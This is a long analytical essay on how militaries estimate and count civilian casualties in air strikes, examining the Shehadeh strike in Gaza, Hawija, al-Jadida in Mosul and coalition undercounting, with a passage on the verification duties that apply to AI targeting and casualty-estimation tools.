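The commission called the deaths disproportionate but found no reason to suspect a crime. These findings are compatible because lawyers judge proportionality by whether a reasonable commander in the same position would have expected the civilian harm to be excessive (the "reasonable commander" test), not by the outcome. A commander who reasonably expects two deaths does not break the rule if twenty people die. Attacking despite expecting excessive deaths does break it, even if the bomb fails to explode.

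Ignorance of the likely harm to civilians is not always a defence. The *Joint Symposium*, a discussion of proportionality on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that the relevant harm includes what the attacker should have foreseen at the time. What a commander should have foreseen depends partly on what the commander should have found out, so the duty to take feasible precautions also affects the proportionality test. *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, Krebs's policy paper on the Shehadeh commission, cites a treaty that defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the military and humanitarian circumstances of the time.

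A reasonable commander could probably have found out more about the shacks. Air Force photographs showed water tanks and satellite dishes on their roofs, which suggests that people lived there. According to Meyerstein, the newspaper *Ha'aretz* reported that nobody analysed the army's aerial photographs until after the attack. If so, the fear of alerting Shehadeh does not excuse the failure, because studying existing photographs would not have alerted anyone. Planners also had some time to study them. They postponed the strike several times between its approval on 19 July and the attack on 22 July, because they had evidence that Shehadeh's daughter or other children were nearby.

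The choice of a night attack also looks doubtful. Planners defended it as a way to reduce civilian harm, which would make sense for a garage that people used only by day. But families slept in the shacks, so an attack was likely to harm the most civilians at night.

Soon after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2002) called it "a clear failure to take all feasible precautions". The commission disagreed, treating the evidence about the shacks as speculative and holding that planners had no "positive information" that people lived in them. Krebs objects that the commission never considered whether Israel had broken the law as a state, separately from whether any individual had committed a crime. This is a serious omission, since a state can fail to take a feasible precaution without any official being criminally responsible.

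### How much certainty the law requires

The presumption of civilian status in *Additional Protocol I* covers doubt about whether a person or a house is a lawful target, but it provides no rule for counting people who may be inside the building next door.

Lawyers disagree about how much doubt the law permits, even for targets. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, and argue that the law cannot forbid this altogether. They also reject a fixed threshold of certainty, because they think the certainty required depends on the whole situation. They express the relationships between the relevant factors as formulas, but warn against using these to calculate a decision. Instead, they leave it to the reasonable commander to judge when the evidence is sufficient.

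One of Schmitt and Schauss's examples is a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. A patrol about to drive down that road has less time to find out than a drone crew that can keep watching, so the patrol might reasonably act on weaker evidence. Schmitt and Schauss support their approach with the US Defense Department's law of war manual, under which the importance of winning often justifies acting on information that would be too limited in peacetime.

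This flexibility matches how commanders work, but the Shehadeh case shows a danger in it. The commission found that planners gave too little weight to civilians partly because stopping Shehadeh was urgent, the opportunity was rare and they risked losing track of him. A commander who assesses the whole situation could cite the same three facts as reasons to accept less certainty. That conclusion could still be wrong, but the framework sets no clear point at which somebody else could say that the commander had gone too far.

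In Krebs's stricter view, an attacker with inconclusive information about civilians must investigate further, and must treat any remaining uncertainty as evidence that civilians will be harmed unless there is conclusive proof that they won't. Krebs sees this approach in the objections of the ISA's deputy head and the army's head of operations. By contrast, a rule that counts only positive information gives attackers a reason not to investigate, since information they don't collect can't count against a strike.

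Israel's Supreme Court gave some support to the stricter view in a 2006 judgment on targeted killing, holding that in cases of doubt "careful verification is needed before an attack is made". The judges were discussing whether a person was a lawful target, so the passage does not directly settle how to treat uncertain numbers of bystanders.

In a response to Krebs's paper, the Israeli legal scholars Amichai Cohen and Tal Mimran accept the need for precautions and outside review. But they argue that the law requires only the knowledge expected of a reasonable commander, and that Krebs's standard of proof would be almost impossible to meet. They note that an attacker can never be sure of a second chance. Their argument is mainly about identifying targets, where the attacker may be able to learn little about a person in hiding. It is less persuasive about the shacks, because the evidence was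 already in the Air Force's photographs.

### A small chance of many deaths

As an invented example, suppose a strike is certain to kill 2 civilians, and there is a 10 percent chance that the building next door holds 40 people, who would all die. A commander could use the average, which is 6 deaths (2 + 0.1 × 40), use the worst case, which is 42, or ignore the building and count 2. A commander who thought the target justified up to 10 civilian deaths could go ahead with the strike if they used the average or ignored the building, but not if they used the worst case.

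The treaty's phrase "may be expected" is ambiguous about which figure to use. In statistics, an expected value is an average, but in ordinary speech people expect what they think will happen. In this second sense, a commander who is 90 percent sure that a building is empty expects it to be empty.

The reasonable commander test narrows the choice a little, because a reasonable commander who knows of a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 people would almost certainly give it some weight. But one reasonable commander might settle on a figure of 6 and another on a figure much closer to 42. Researchers have since run experiments on how officers apply the rule.

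A fixed threshold gives strange results. If possible deaths count only when they are more likely than not, the 40 people count as zero at a probability of 49 percent and as 40 at 51 percent. Schmitt and Schauss's objection to thresholds suggests an approach closer to using the average number of deaths, where possible deaths matter more as they become more likely. But they do not want commanders to decide by arithmetic, so their approach would also allow a commander to treat a possible massacre as worse than the average implies.

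Under Krebs's rule the commander would start from 42 and would have to check the building. If it were empty, the figure would fall to 2. If nobody could check, the commander would have to change the weapon or the timing, or give up the strike. However, a worst case has no obvious limit. A building that might hold 40 people might conceivably hold 80, and almost any strike in a city would fail the rule if every conceivable crowd counted. The worst case must therefore rest on some evidence, such as water tanks on a roof.

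The "positive information" standard gives 2, because nobody has confirmed that the 40 people are there. This is the least defensible of the three answers, because the figure stays at 2 no matter how large the building is or how little the attacker has tried to look inside.

The planners may not have been so strict. An official told *Ha'aretz* that they thought it highly probable that Shehadeh's wife and daughter were elsewhere, and that the bombing "entailed a certain risk" which seemed reasonable given who Shehadeh was. In Krebs's account of the commission's report, however, planners did anticipate the wife's death. The official described a small chance that planners had weighed and accepted, whereas the commission held that, without positive information, planners could legitimately assume that the daughter was absent.

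A commander who receives only a point estimate cannot apply these rules. The average, 6, does not show that the figure could be 42, and the most likely figure, 2, shows neither that possibility nor the average. In 2002 the planners relied on a most likely figure when they assumed the garage was empty, which left out the chance that a family was sleeping there.

### Proportionality on the evidence and on the facts

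Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms to distinguish two senses of proportionality. An attack is proportionate in the "evidence-relative" sense if the harm is justified on the evidence available to the commander, and in the "fact-relative" sense if the harm that actually results is justified.

In Chapa's example, a commander can achieve the same objective by plan A or plan B. The evidence suggests that A will kill 10 civilians and B will kill 100. The objective justifies 10 deaths but not 100, so the commander chooses A. For reasons that nobody could have anticipated, A kills 100 people, and B would have killed 10, so the choice was wrong given the facts even though it was right given the evidence.

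Chapa would use the evidence the commander had to decide whether to blame the commander, and the facts to decide whether the harm was just. Critics object that fact-relative theories cannot guide a commander, who does not have the facts in advance. Chapa replies that the two judgements are connected, because better evidence leads to better predictions, which reduce the actual harm. Armed forces therefore have a moral duty to improve the evidence that their commanders receive.

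The commission's conclusions fit this distinction, since it judged the strike acceptable on the evidence and disproportionate on the facts. But the error in Gaza could have been anticipated, unlike the one in Chapa's example. Whether the strike was acceptable on the evidence also depends on whose evidence counts. The minister had heard nothing about the shacks, Yaalon had heard a forecast of deaths there, and the Air Force had photographs suggesting that people lived in them. If the test used only what reached the person who gave final approval, an organisation could make a strike look more reasonable by telling that person less.

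Chapa also traces how much more accurate bombs have become. In the Second World War, half of the bombs on a typical US raid landed within about 1,200 feet of the aim point. By the Vietnam War, laser-guided bombs had cut that distance to about 25 feet. As bombs become more accurate, a larger share of the remaining error comes from not knowing who is there, and militaries now hope software will help them find out.

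### The duty to verify and AI tools

Most legal discussion of AI decision support systems has concentrated on how long the operator has to decide, what they know about the system and whether they trust it too much. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that this focus on the operator is too narrow. The duty to verify exists to reduce the probability of attacking civilians by mistake. Decisions made long before an operator sees a result can raise or lower that probability, so the duty should cover those decisions too.

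The article divides the process into stages. First, a force decides which groups of people or objects it may lawfully attack. It then chooses a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets. The method could be a soldier's observation, manual analysis of data or an AI system. Next, the force chooses which features the sorting will depend on. Finally, it classifies a particular person, and identifies and locates them for an attack.

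The article uses press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, as an illustration, but notes that their accuracy is disputed. According to those reports, the software gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as militants. An operator then checked only that each person was male. If that is correct, the operator could not have noticed that the software was relying on a misleading feature or that the threshold was too low. Only the people who built, tested and configured the system could have corrected those errors. Israel responded that its forces verify targets in the same way whether or not they use AI.

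The same reasoning applies to testing, because a force that has never measured how often its software mistakes civilians for fighters cannot know whether using it makes such mistakes more or less likely. Chapa similarly argues, on ethical grounds, that armed forces must reduce the uncertainty that AI brings, both by improving the algorithms and by teaching commanders how the algorithms fail.

This argument is about verifying targets, but it can be extended to casualty estimates. Following a study by the ICRC, Krebs lists among the rules of customary law a duty to do everything feasible to assess whether an attack may cause excessive harm to civilians. If "everything feasible" covers the design of a tool that selects targets, it presumably also covers the design of one that counts bystanders, including one that relies on phone data, as in Gaza since 2023. For example, a programmer has to decide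 what the software will show for a building it has no data on. If the programmer enters zero, the software will repeat the mistake of 2002 in every strike where data is missing, and an operator who sees only the total cannot tell an empty building from one that nobody has checked.

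## Secondary explosions at Hawija in 2015 and Mosul in 2017

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq held by the Islamic State (ISIS). The collateral damage estimate for the strike was zero civilian casualties, but the US estimation method leaves out secondary explosions. The bombs set off explosives inside the factory, and at least 70 civilians died.

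### The plan for Hawija

The fullest account of the strike comes from a Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager. US specialists first calculated that destroying the factory would take five 500-pound-class bombs. That plan was apparently rated "CDE 5 high", and the coalition's cut-off value was zero, so planners looked for other weapons. They chose one 500-pound-class bomb and five 250-pound bombs whose casings produce fewer fragments. The new plan was rated "CDE 5 low", with one expected casualty by day (a guard) and none at night.

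The head of targeting at US Central Command wrote that staff had "spent hours working and reworking this target just to make the CDE 'executable'", according to emails quoted by The Intercept (2022). A member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, later called this a "paper reality" and suggested that planners had kept calculating until they reached zero. The criticism is partly unfair, because analysts are supposed to look for less harmful weapons, and lighter bombs endanger fewer people nearby. But the new weapons reduced only the danger from the bombs themselves, and even a 250-pound bomb can set off a store of explosives.

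Dutch officers at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar could refuse a strike on their country's behalf. They objected to the planned time of 21:00, when people would be outside to cool off or walking home from a mosque through the industrial zone around the factory. After some resistance, the US planner moved the attack to midnight.

The heaviest bomb failed to explode. The first of the smaller ones hit a fraction of a second later, and the explosion that followed was so large that the pilots could not see the other four land. The explosion reached 400 feet (about 120 metres) from the target, and the visible shock wave travelled beyond 750 feet, according to US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015). CENTCOM's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015) gives totals of 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged.

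The figure of at least 70 deaths comes from the Sorgdrager commission. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which worked with partners to interview 119 affected civilians, counts at least 85. Some of the dead had fled to Hawija from other parts of Iraq, which probably makes an exact count harder.

### What the planners knew

Planners knew that the factory contained explosives and that ISIS used the site to store and distribute weapons. At a meeting on 29 May, four days before the strike, they saw images recording about six detections of home-made explosives there in April and May. Each observation had lasted a few minutes, and none included a quantity.

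In a June 2015 email cited by The Intercept, Dutch foreign ministry officials wrote that the amount was probably more than 18,060 kilograms, over 20 times the combined weight of all six bombs, including their casings. They probably wrote the email after the strike, so it is better evidence of the scale of the hazard than of what the planners knew.

The planners also had reason to worry about people nearby, because three residential neighbourhoods lay in a half-circle around the site. The CIA agreed that the factory was an ISIS target but warned of possible collateral damage because of the homes next to it. People, including displaced families, also lived in the industrial zone itself. The Sorgdrager commission could not establish how long analysts had watched the area, or whether they had studied civilian life around the factory as well as activity inside it.

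Little of this information reached the Dutch. One of the officers in Qatar remembered no residential area within a few hundred metres of the target, although the US damage assessment placed one about 150 metres to the north. A pilot told the commission that the crews had not known exactly where the homes were. Their target file did mention the six detections of explosives. In October 2014, a Dutch soldier in Qatar noted about another strike that the Dutch had to trust the US collateral damage calculations because they were not allowed to see them (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026, addendum).

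Moving the attack to midnight made sense if people only worked in the zone or passed through it. For families who slept there, midnight was no safer than nine in the evening. Similarly, attacking at night in Gaza in 2002 did not protect the families in the shacks. The commission still judged that the Dutch officers had acted carefully in changing the time, which seems fair given what the officers had heard about the area.

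### Why nobody expected a large explosion

Earlier strikes had reassured the Dutch. Their detachment commander recalled at least four attacks on similar factories in May 2015, none with unusual results. Secondary explosions had been about as large as the bomb's own explosion, or smaller. The two officers in Qatar told the Sorgdrager commission that they had not assessed the risk further and did not see doing so as part of their job. One of them had earlier told Dutch military police that nobody could establish what was inside the building, and that fertiliser and drums of liquid do not explode until prepared for use.

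The detachment commander later said that the Dutch had assessed secondary explosions themselves, as they always did, but the officers' statements contradict this. The commission also found that Dutch forces had not systematically analysed or archived their experience with such targets, so their reassurance came largely from memory.

The US Army investigator made a similar argument with more cases, citing 13 other recent strikes on bomb factories. None had caused collateral damage that would have led anyone to expect the devastation at Hawija. But some of those strikes took place after Hawija, so they cannot have informed the decision. Even 13 earlier strikes would have been weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If one factory in ten held enough explosives to wreck a neighbourhood, the chance of 13 strikes in a row without a disaster would still be about 25 percent (0.9 to the power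 of 13). Planners could reasonably conclude that strikes on most bomb factories would not cause a disaster, but they couldn't rule out that a particular strike would.

### Whether the danger was foreseeable

The head of targeting defended the estimate as "a perfectly accurate CDE call" and doubted that anyone could have predicted the size of the explosion. US Army Central's investigator largely agreed. He or she found that the strike was lawful and that planners had understood the risk of secondary explosions and followed the correct procedures, but recommended assuming that any attack on such a factory will cause secondary explosions "to some degree". Dutch prosecutors completed their own inquiry in November 2017 and concluded that the Dutch could not have foreseen disproportionate harm from the weapons they used.

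The Sorgdrager commission placed more of the blame on decisions made before the strike. Its main finding was that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives. It also found that US and Dutch forces should have known that people lived in the industrial zone. In its view, the responsible US commander knew that limited intelligence and nearby homes made the strike risky, but went ahead because ISIS car bombs were killing so many people.

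These findings conflict less than they seem to. Planners may have been able to foresee a dangerous explosion even though nobody could have calculated its size from six detections without quantities. Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch similarly told The Intercept that planners can know explosives are present, and even roughly how large a blast might be, without being able to determine its effects.

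The distinction affects proportionality. US planners expected the strike to "moderately degrade" ISIS's ability to build car bombs for its offensive in the Tigris valley. A moderate gain is easy to weigh against no expected casualties, but the decision would have been much harder if it had included even a small chance of dozens of deaths.

### The Dutch response, 2015 to 2026

The Dutch defence ministry heard the morning after the strike that civilians had probably died, according to a timeline by PAX. On 15 June the minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, received a US report that found claims of up to 74 deaths credible. Eight days later the government told parliament that it knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch air strikes in Iraq. The public learned of the Dutch role only in October 2019, from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC.

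In 2020 the Dutch government said the Netherlands was "responsible but not liable" because the target was legitimate, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. It refused to compensate individuals and instead set aside 4.4 million euros for reconstruction projects, which the Sorgdrager commission later called "too little, too late". On 14 March 2025 the cabinet responded to the commission's report by apologizing and listing reforms, which Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* describes.

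Less than two weeks later, the ministry found video that it had told the commission no longer existed. A Dutch pilot had filmed Hawija the morning after the attack, and the footage shows the explosion destroyed part of a neighbouring residential area. The commission reopened its inquiry and, in January 2026, described the ministry's archives as disorderly.

Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, visited Hawija that month. Shafaq News' *Netherlands pledges reparations for 2015 Hawija strike* (2026) reported the promise in its headline, while families of the dead were still calling for compensation. In another Shafaq News report, a Dutch representative apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". That explanation is incomplete, because the intelligence did show that there were explosives in the factory, though not how much, and the calculation had no way to include that information.

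### The house in al-Jadida

The US also cited a secondary explosion in its explanation of a strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. Iraqi special forces were advancing into the al-Jadida district when two ISIS snipers began firing at them from the second storey of a house. At 08:24 a coalition aircraft dropped one GBU-38, a guided 500-pound-class bomb containing 192 pounds of explosive, and the house collapsed.

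Isler (2017), the investigating officer, found in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the collapse killed the snipers and 101 civilians, and that four more civilians died next door. Isler could not determine what happened to another 36 people reported by witnesses and the media. Most of the people inside had lost their homes to ISIS fighters, and a well-known neighbour had invited them to shelter on the lower floors.

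The officer who approved the strike had chosen a delayed fuze and expected the damage to stay on the second storey. Engineers who analysed the bomb afterwards calculated that it should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building. Isler concluded that the bomb had set off at least four times its own amount of explosive, which ISIS had placed at the back of the same storey.

Isler gives two pieces of physical evidence for a secondary explosion. Samples from the site contained PETN and nitroglycerin, which did not match the contents of the bomb. The crater and the worst structural damage were also at the rear of the house, but the bomb had come through the roof at the front. The location of the damage is probably the stronger evidence, because residue could have several sources in a district where ISIS had been planting bombs. However, coalition specialists did all of the analysis,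 so the military responsible for the strike was also judging what caused the damage.

Other accounts differ on the number of deaths and on who was to blame. A US military casualty file published by Airwars (2022) summarises reports that 230 or even 520 civilians died in al-Jadida. Residents and press sources attributed the deaths to air strikes. The Iraqi military gave a figure of 61 and blamed ISIS, while Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies.

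The civil defence count is compatible with Isler's, because 105 confirmed deaths and 36 missing people add up to 141. The highest figures are harder to reconcile, but they may include people who died in other buildings, since the coalition carried out 81 weapons engagements in support of the Iraqi advance that day. The residents' account contradicts the Iraqi military's version but does not settle whether the house contained explosives. An air strike could have caused the deaths either by itself or by setting off explosives stored there.

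Isler also concluded that the approving officer "could not have predicted" that civilians were in the building. Iraqi soldiers had watched the sector for three days without seeing anyone enter the house, but more than 100 people were inside. Isler notes that fighters moved between houses unseen through holes they had knocked in the walls. The summary does not make clear whether the soldiers knew about such holes before the strike. If they did, they had reason to doubt that they could see everyone who entered a building.

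The explosives in the al-Jadida house were a more complete surprise than those at Hawija. Coalition forces had seen ISIS plant bombs and prepare car bombs in the area, so they could have guessed that some houses contained explosives, but they had no particular reason to suspect this one. They also had much less time than at Hawija, where planners had known about the factory for about six months. The Iraqi assault in al-Jadida had begun less than an hour and a half before the bomb fell.

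If planners had known about the people in the al-Jadida house, they would have judged the strike very differently even without the explosives, because it meant bombing the storey above a crowded shelter. The Hawija estimate was wrong mainly because it left out a danger that planners had evidence of, whereas the al-Jadida estimate was wrong because planners did not know what was in the house. With a better form of reporting, they could only have told the commander that nobody had seen inside.

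### How an omitted hazard becomes a zero

The expected number of casualties at a bomb factory has two parts:

Expected casualties = casualties from the bombs + (chance of a large secondary explosion × casualties if it happens)

The US method calculates only the first part. If the total given to the commander includes nothing for the second part, the effect is the same as setting the chance of a large explosion to zero, which no analyst at Hawija would have defended. The 2012 version of the instruction, in force at the time, told commanders to bear the additional risk in mind. But a warning in a manual is easy to overlook when the commander also has a calculated figure for the strike.

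The head of targeting argued that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". That is a good reason not to report a precise figure, but leaving these effects out of the estimate counts them as exactly zero, which was far too low at Hawija. Calling the estimate "perfectly accurate" also implies that deaths from an omitted cause are not an error, in which case the military has no reason to correct the method after they occur.

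Leaving out secondary explosions mattered more because the cut-off was zero. Analysts round up, so a 1 percent chance of 70 casualties, which averages 0.7, would have become 1 and exceeded the cut-off. Counting secondary explosions would therefore have put most attacks on bomb factories in towns over the cut-off. A higher authority could still have approved these attacks, but would have had to accept the risk openly. This partly answers the objection that counting secondary explosions would have protected factories whose bombs killed civilians across Iraq.

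### What a planner could have written

The planners could have described the hazard without calculating it, using only information they already had. For example, they could have written: "We expect no casualties at night from the bombs alone. This estimate excludes the effects of explosives stored at the target. Analysts have detected explosives there about six times since April, but the quantity is unknown. There are homes nearby, and people may also sleep in the industrial zone."

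They could also have estimated how far a large explosion might reach. As a rule of thumb in blast engineering, the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the quantity of explosive. Eight times as much explosive therefore only doubles the distance, so even a poor guess about the quantity gives a usable range. The following example applies this rule to invented numbers.

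| Explosives at the site | Planner's probability | Radius of heavy damage | Civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 80% | 50 metres | 0 |
| 8 tonnes | 15% | 100 metres | 20 |
| 27 tonnes | 5% | 150 metres | 80 |

The most likely result is still zero casualties. The average is 7 (0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 80), and there is a one-in-five chance of at least 20. The probabilities would be guesses, and a commander might trust them too much because they appear in a table. A planner who could not justify them could report only the quantities, distances and casualties. That would still show how much explosive would endanger the nearest homes.

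At al-Jadida, a planner could have written only that observers had seen no civilians, that nobody had checked inside the house, and that ISIS was placing explosives in the district. Such a note would have been honest, but it might have applied to almost every house the Iraqi forces were about to attack. It would have given the approving officer a reason to look for a weapon less likely to bring down a building, though the Iraqi soldiers were under fire while they waited.

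The Hawija warning could have changed who carried out the strike, or whether it happened. An Iraqi commander who approved the strike and later became defence minister told the Sorgdrager commission that the factory had to be destroyed even though people died. The Dutch had a stricter rule, which the head of their armed forces summarised to members of parliament in 2017 as no strike if there was a chance of civilian casualties. Dutch officers had already refused to attack at nine in the evening because people might be outside, so they would probably have objected to an estimate that mentioned an unknown quantity of explosives near homes.

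## Estimates compared with outcomes in Iraq, Syria and Kabul, 2014 to 2021

The strikes on Hawija and al-Jadida were exceptionally deadly, so they are a poor guide to how often casualty estimates are wrong. Measuring that requires comparing many estimates with outcomes. The figure most favourable to the US method comes from Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, who reported that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 percent of the pre-planned operations in which US Central Command followed the collateral damage methodology. Two journalists who later visited bombed sites in Iraq found civilian deaths in one strike out of five.

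### What the figure of under 1 percent counts

In *Guest Post*, a summary of the study for the website Lawfare, McNeal attributes 70 percent of this small group of incidents to failed positive identification and 22 percent to weapon malfunctions. In the other 8 percent, a commander had knowingly accepted civilian harm as proportionate. If these numbers are right, fewer than one operation in 1,000 caused casualties that a commander had knowingly accepted.

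McNeal drew on field interviews, training materials, press accounts, and documents released by the government or published by WikiLeaks. The summary includes neither the number of operations nor the method used to count casualties. McNeal posted the draft study in November 2011, according to Opinio Juris' *Greg McNeal on Collateral Damage and Targeted Killing* (2011), so the figure predates the campaign against ISIS.

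"Pre-planned" also excludes close air support, in which troops under fire call for a strike, and cases where a pilot acts in self-defence. These make up a large part of any air war. McNeal notes that one special operations task force in Afghanistan found civilian casualties more likely when close air support hit compounds. Civilian casualty incidents fell sharply after its commander restricted those strikes.

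Even for pre-planned operations, the figure doesn't measure whether the estimates were accurate. If staff forecast 3 casualties, the operation counts as one incident whether the strike causes 3 or 30. McNeal's three causes add up to 100 percent, so they exclude strikes that hit the right target with a working bomb but killed bystanders nobody expected, as happened in Gaza in 2002. There were probably some such strikes, which the military either filed under another cause or never detected.

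The breakdown by cause may be more informative than the headline rate. Misidentification and malfunctions account for 92 percent of the recorded incidents, and the method's calculations cover neither.

### A survey of bombed sites in northern Iraq

*The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's investigation for The New York Times Magazine, began with the places where bombs had landed. From April 2016 to June 2017 Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 of them, and they also went to the US base in Qatar from which officers directed the coalition's strikes, Common Dreams (2017) reported. They interviewed witnesses and military officers, and gave the coalition the coordinates of every location to find out whether its aircraft or Iraq's had bombed it. Their final sample contained 103 air strikes in one part of northern Iraq, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

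One in five of the coalition strikes in the survey had killed civilians. The coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). The survey's rate was about 31 times the official one.

Chance alone cannot explain the gap. If the 103 strikes were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between about 13 and 29 percent, and even 13 percent is 20 times the official rate. But the sample came from one region, and strikes on open desert would presumably kill fewer civilians than strikes on towns. Journalists may also be more likely to hear about a strike if somebody died in it. Applying the one-in-five rate to all 14,000 strikes would therefore be risky.

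One strike in the investigation hit the Mosul home of Basim Razzo in September 2015. The coalition had mistaken the house for an ISIS headquarters, and the strike killed four members of his family, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017). Officials eventually admitted the error.

Chris Umphres, an Air Force captain who assessed allegations of civilian casualties, told the journalists Khan and Gopal that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" of where it had used its weapons. In *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018), an extract from their article, they write that this was not always true. Three weeks after they published the survey, the coalition had still not responded publicly.

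### The Pentagon's own assessments

Khan also wanted to see how the military had investigated such deaths. The New York Times used freedom of information requests, beginning in March 2017, and then lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. The assessments cover air strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, and the newspaper published hundreds of them in *The Civilian Casualty Files*.

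Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found repeated cases of flawed intelligence and faulty targeting in these documents, with little accountability. Reporters then visited the sites of a sample of strikes, some where the military had accepted the report of casualties and some where it had not. They found hundreds of deaths missing from the official count of 1,417 for the air campaign in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times concluded that the military had dismissed many allegations with hardly any evaluation.

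These files can't be used to calculate a rate comparable to one in five, because they contain only strikes that somebody had reported. They are more useful for showing how the coalition handled reports. According to Airwars, which had sent the coalition information on 70 of the cases, most cases ended at an initial assessment, essentially a list of yes-or-no questions on which a single "no" made the allegation "non-credible". Only seven of the 70 went on to a further stage of review. In at least 18 cases, the coalition closed the file before Airwars had replied to the coalition's questions. Airwars was judging how the coalition had treated Airwars's own work, but a RAND study ordered by Congress found similar weaknesses.

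### How missing evidence became a finding of no harm

Planners can calibrate their estimates only if somebody counts the casualties after each strike. US rules now require this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) divides the work after a strike into battle damage assessment, which covers the target; munitions effectiveness assessment, which covers the weapon; and collateral damage assessment, which covers everything else. In collateral damage assessment, analysts compare the damage they find with the estimate made before the strike. Calibration needs this comparison, but it was optional until 2019, as McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) point out in the RAND study *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. Commanders were free to skip it for every strike in the Times files.

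McNerney and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people and examined a random sample from over 3,000 assessments and related records. They found that intelligence staff usually checked whether a strike had achieved its military purpose and then moved on to the next target, unless somebody reported civilian harm.

Staff who did look for casualties relied mostly on aerial video, which is poor at finding them, especially when bodies lie under a collapsed roof. In 19 of 21 cases from Afghanistan in 2010, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties that the video assessments had missed. Troops in Afghanistan could often inspect the site, but the coalition had few soldiers on the ground in the campaign against ISIS, and commanders competed for the drones.

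This blind spot affects the largest incidents most. Military sources helped identify 168 of 191 incidents that the Pentagon accepted as credible in the campaign against ISIS. Yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sensors are good at detecting a few people hit in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at detecting a family inside a building.

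Officially, a report of civilian casualties was credible if it was "more likely than not" to be true, which officials understood as a probability of 51 percent. But McNerney and colleagues found that staff assessing a strike on a building often wanted positive proof from the military's own sources. If the video showed no casualties, they rejected the report.

A hypothetical example shows how little such a video proves. Suppose that a detailed report from local people makes it 60 percent likely that a strike on a building killed civilians, and that video misses civilian deaths in 19 out of 20 such strikes. If the video shows no civilian deaths, the probability falls only to about 59 percent, so the report still meets the official standard.

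One such rejection involved a school in the Raqqa area of Syria. US forces bombed it on 20 March 2017, believing that about 30 ISIS fighters were using it. The military first found reports of civilian deaths not credible because it had no image confirming them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few of them survived. The military changed its finding after Human Rights Watch sent it this evidence. Its first finding followed the same reasoning as the Israeli commission on the Shehadeh strike, which held that planners could ignore people in the shacks if they had no "positive information" about them.

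Even a correctly applied threshold can distort the total. If ten reports each have a 40 percent chance of being true, about four of them are probably true, but none are added to the official count. McNerney and colleagues recommend a range of casualty estimates instead.

Poor records made this harder. Staff typed some strike logs by hand, and some people assessing allegations could not access the classified network that held the combat assessments. When the military replaced the system that stored strike videos, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten had to reconstruct three days of bombing to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022), Michael McNerney told reporters that the team had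 called the data management "a hot mess". The Pentagon responded with reforms that it later cut back.

McNerney and colleagues set the official counts beside independent ones:

| Place and period | What they counted | US or coalition figure | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of Raqqa, 2017 | Civilians killed or injured | 240 | 774 to 1,600 |
| Syria, 2019 | Civilians killed | 21 | 490 to 1,118 |
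| Afghanistan, 2019 | Civilians killed | 108 | 559 |

The independent figures are also inexact, because outside groups lack the military's strike records and often depend on local news and social media. Their totals can be too high, but for Syria in 2019, even the lowest independent figure is more than 20 times the official one.

The RAND researchers did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In a companion study of Raqqa, they blamed civilian casualties mainly on conditions in the city and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

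### The proposal to recalibrate the method

Larry Lewis, one of the RAND team, had already argued that undercounting was a symptom of a deeper problem. *Civilian Casualties*, an article he co-wrote for Just Security in March 2018, stated that the collateral damage estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". It proposed comparing past estimates with the results of the strikes to find types of strike where the estimates were regularly wrong. Planners could then correct estimates that were too low, and commanders could carry out strikes that they had been avoiding needlessly because the estimates were too high. The article also suggested using machine learning to improve the estimates, and more surveillance to learn how civilians live near a target.

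A Joint Staff study had already called for the same check in 2010. Lewis told Defense Daily that nothing had happened because no money was set aside and there was "no proponency for this kind of work", meaning that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for promoting it. By 2019 the US military required analysts to use a software tool called DCiDE for these estimates. Asked whether the tool had reduced civilian harm, Lewis replied that "we don't really have an answer". The Pentagon says it already updates the method with analysis of strikes. This is compatible with Lewis's account, because the Pentagon can revise weapon tables without checking casualty forecasts against deaths.

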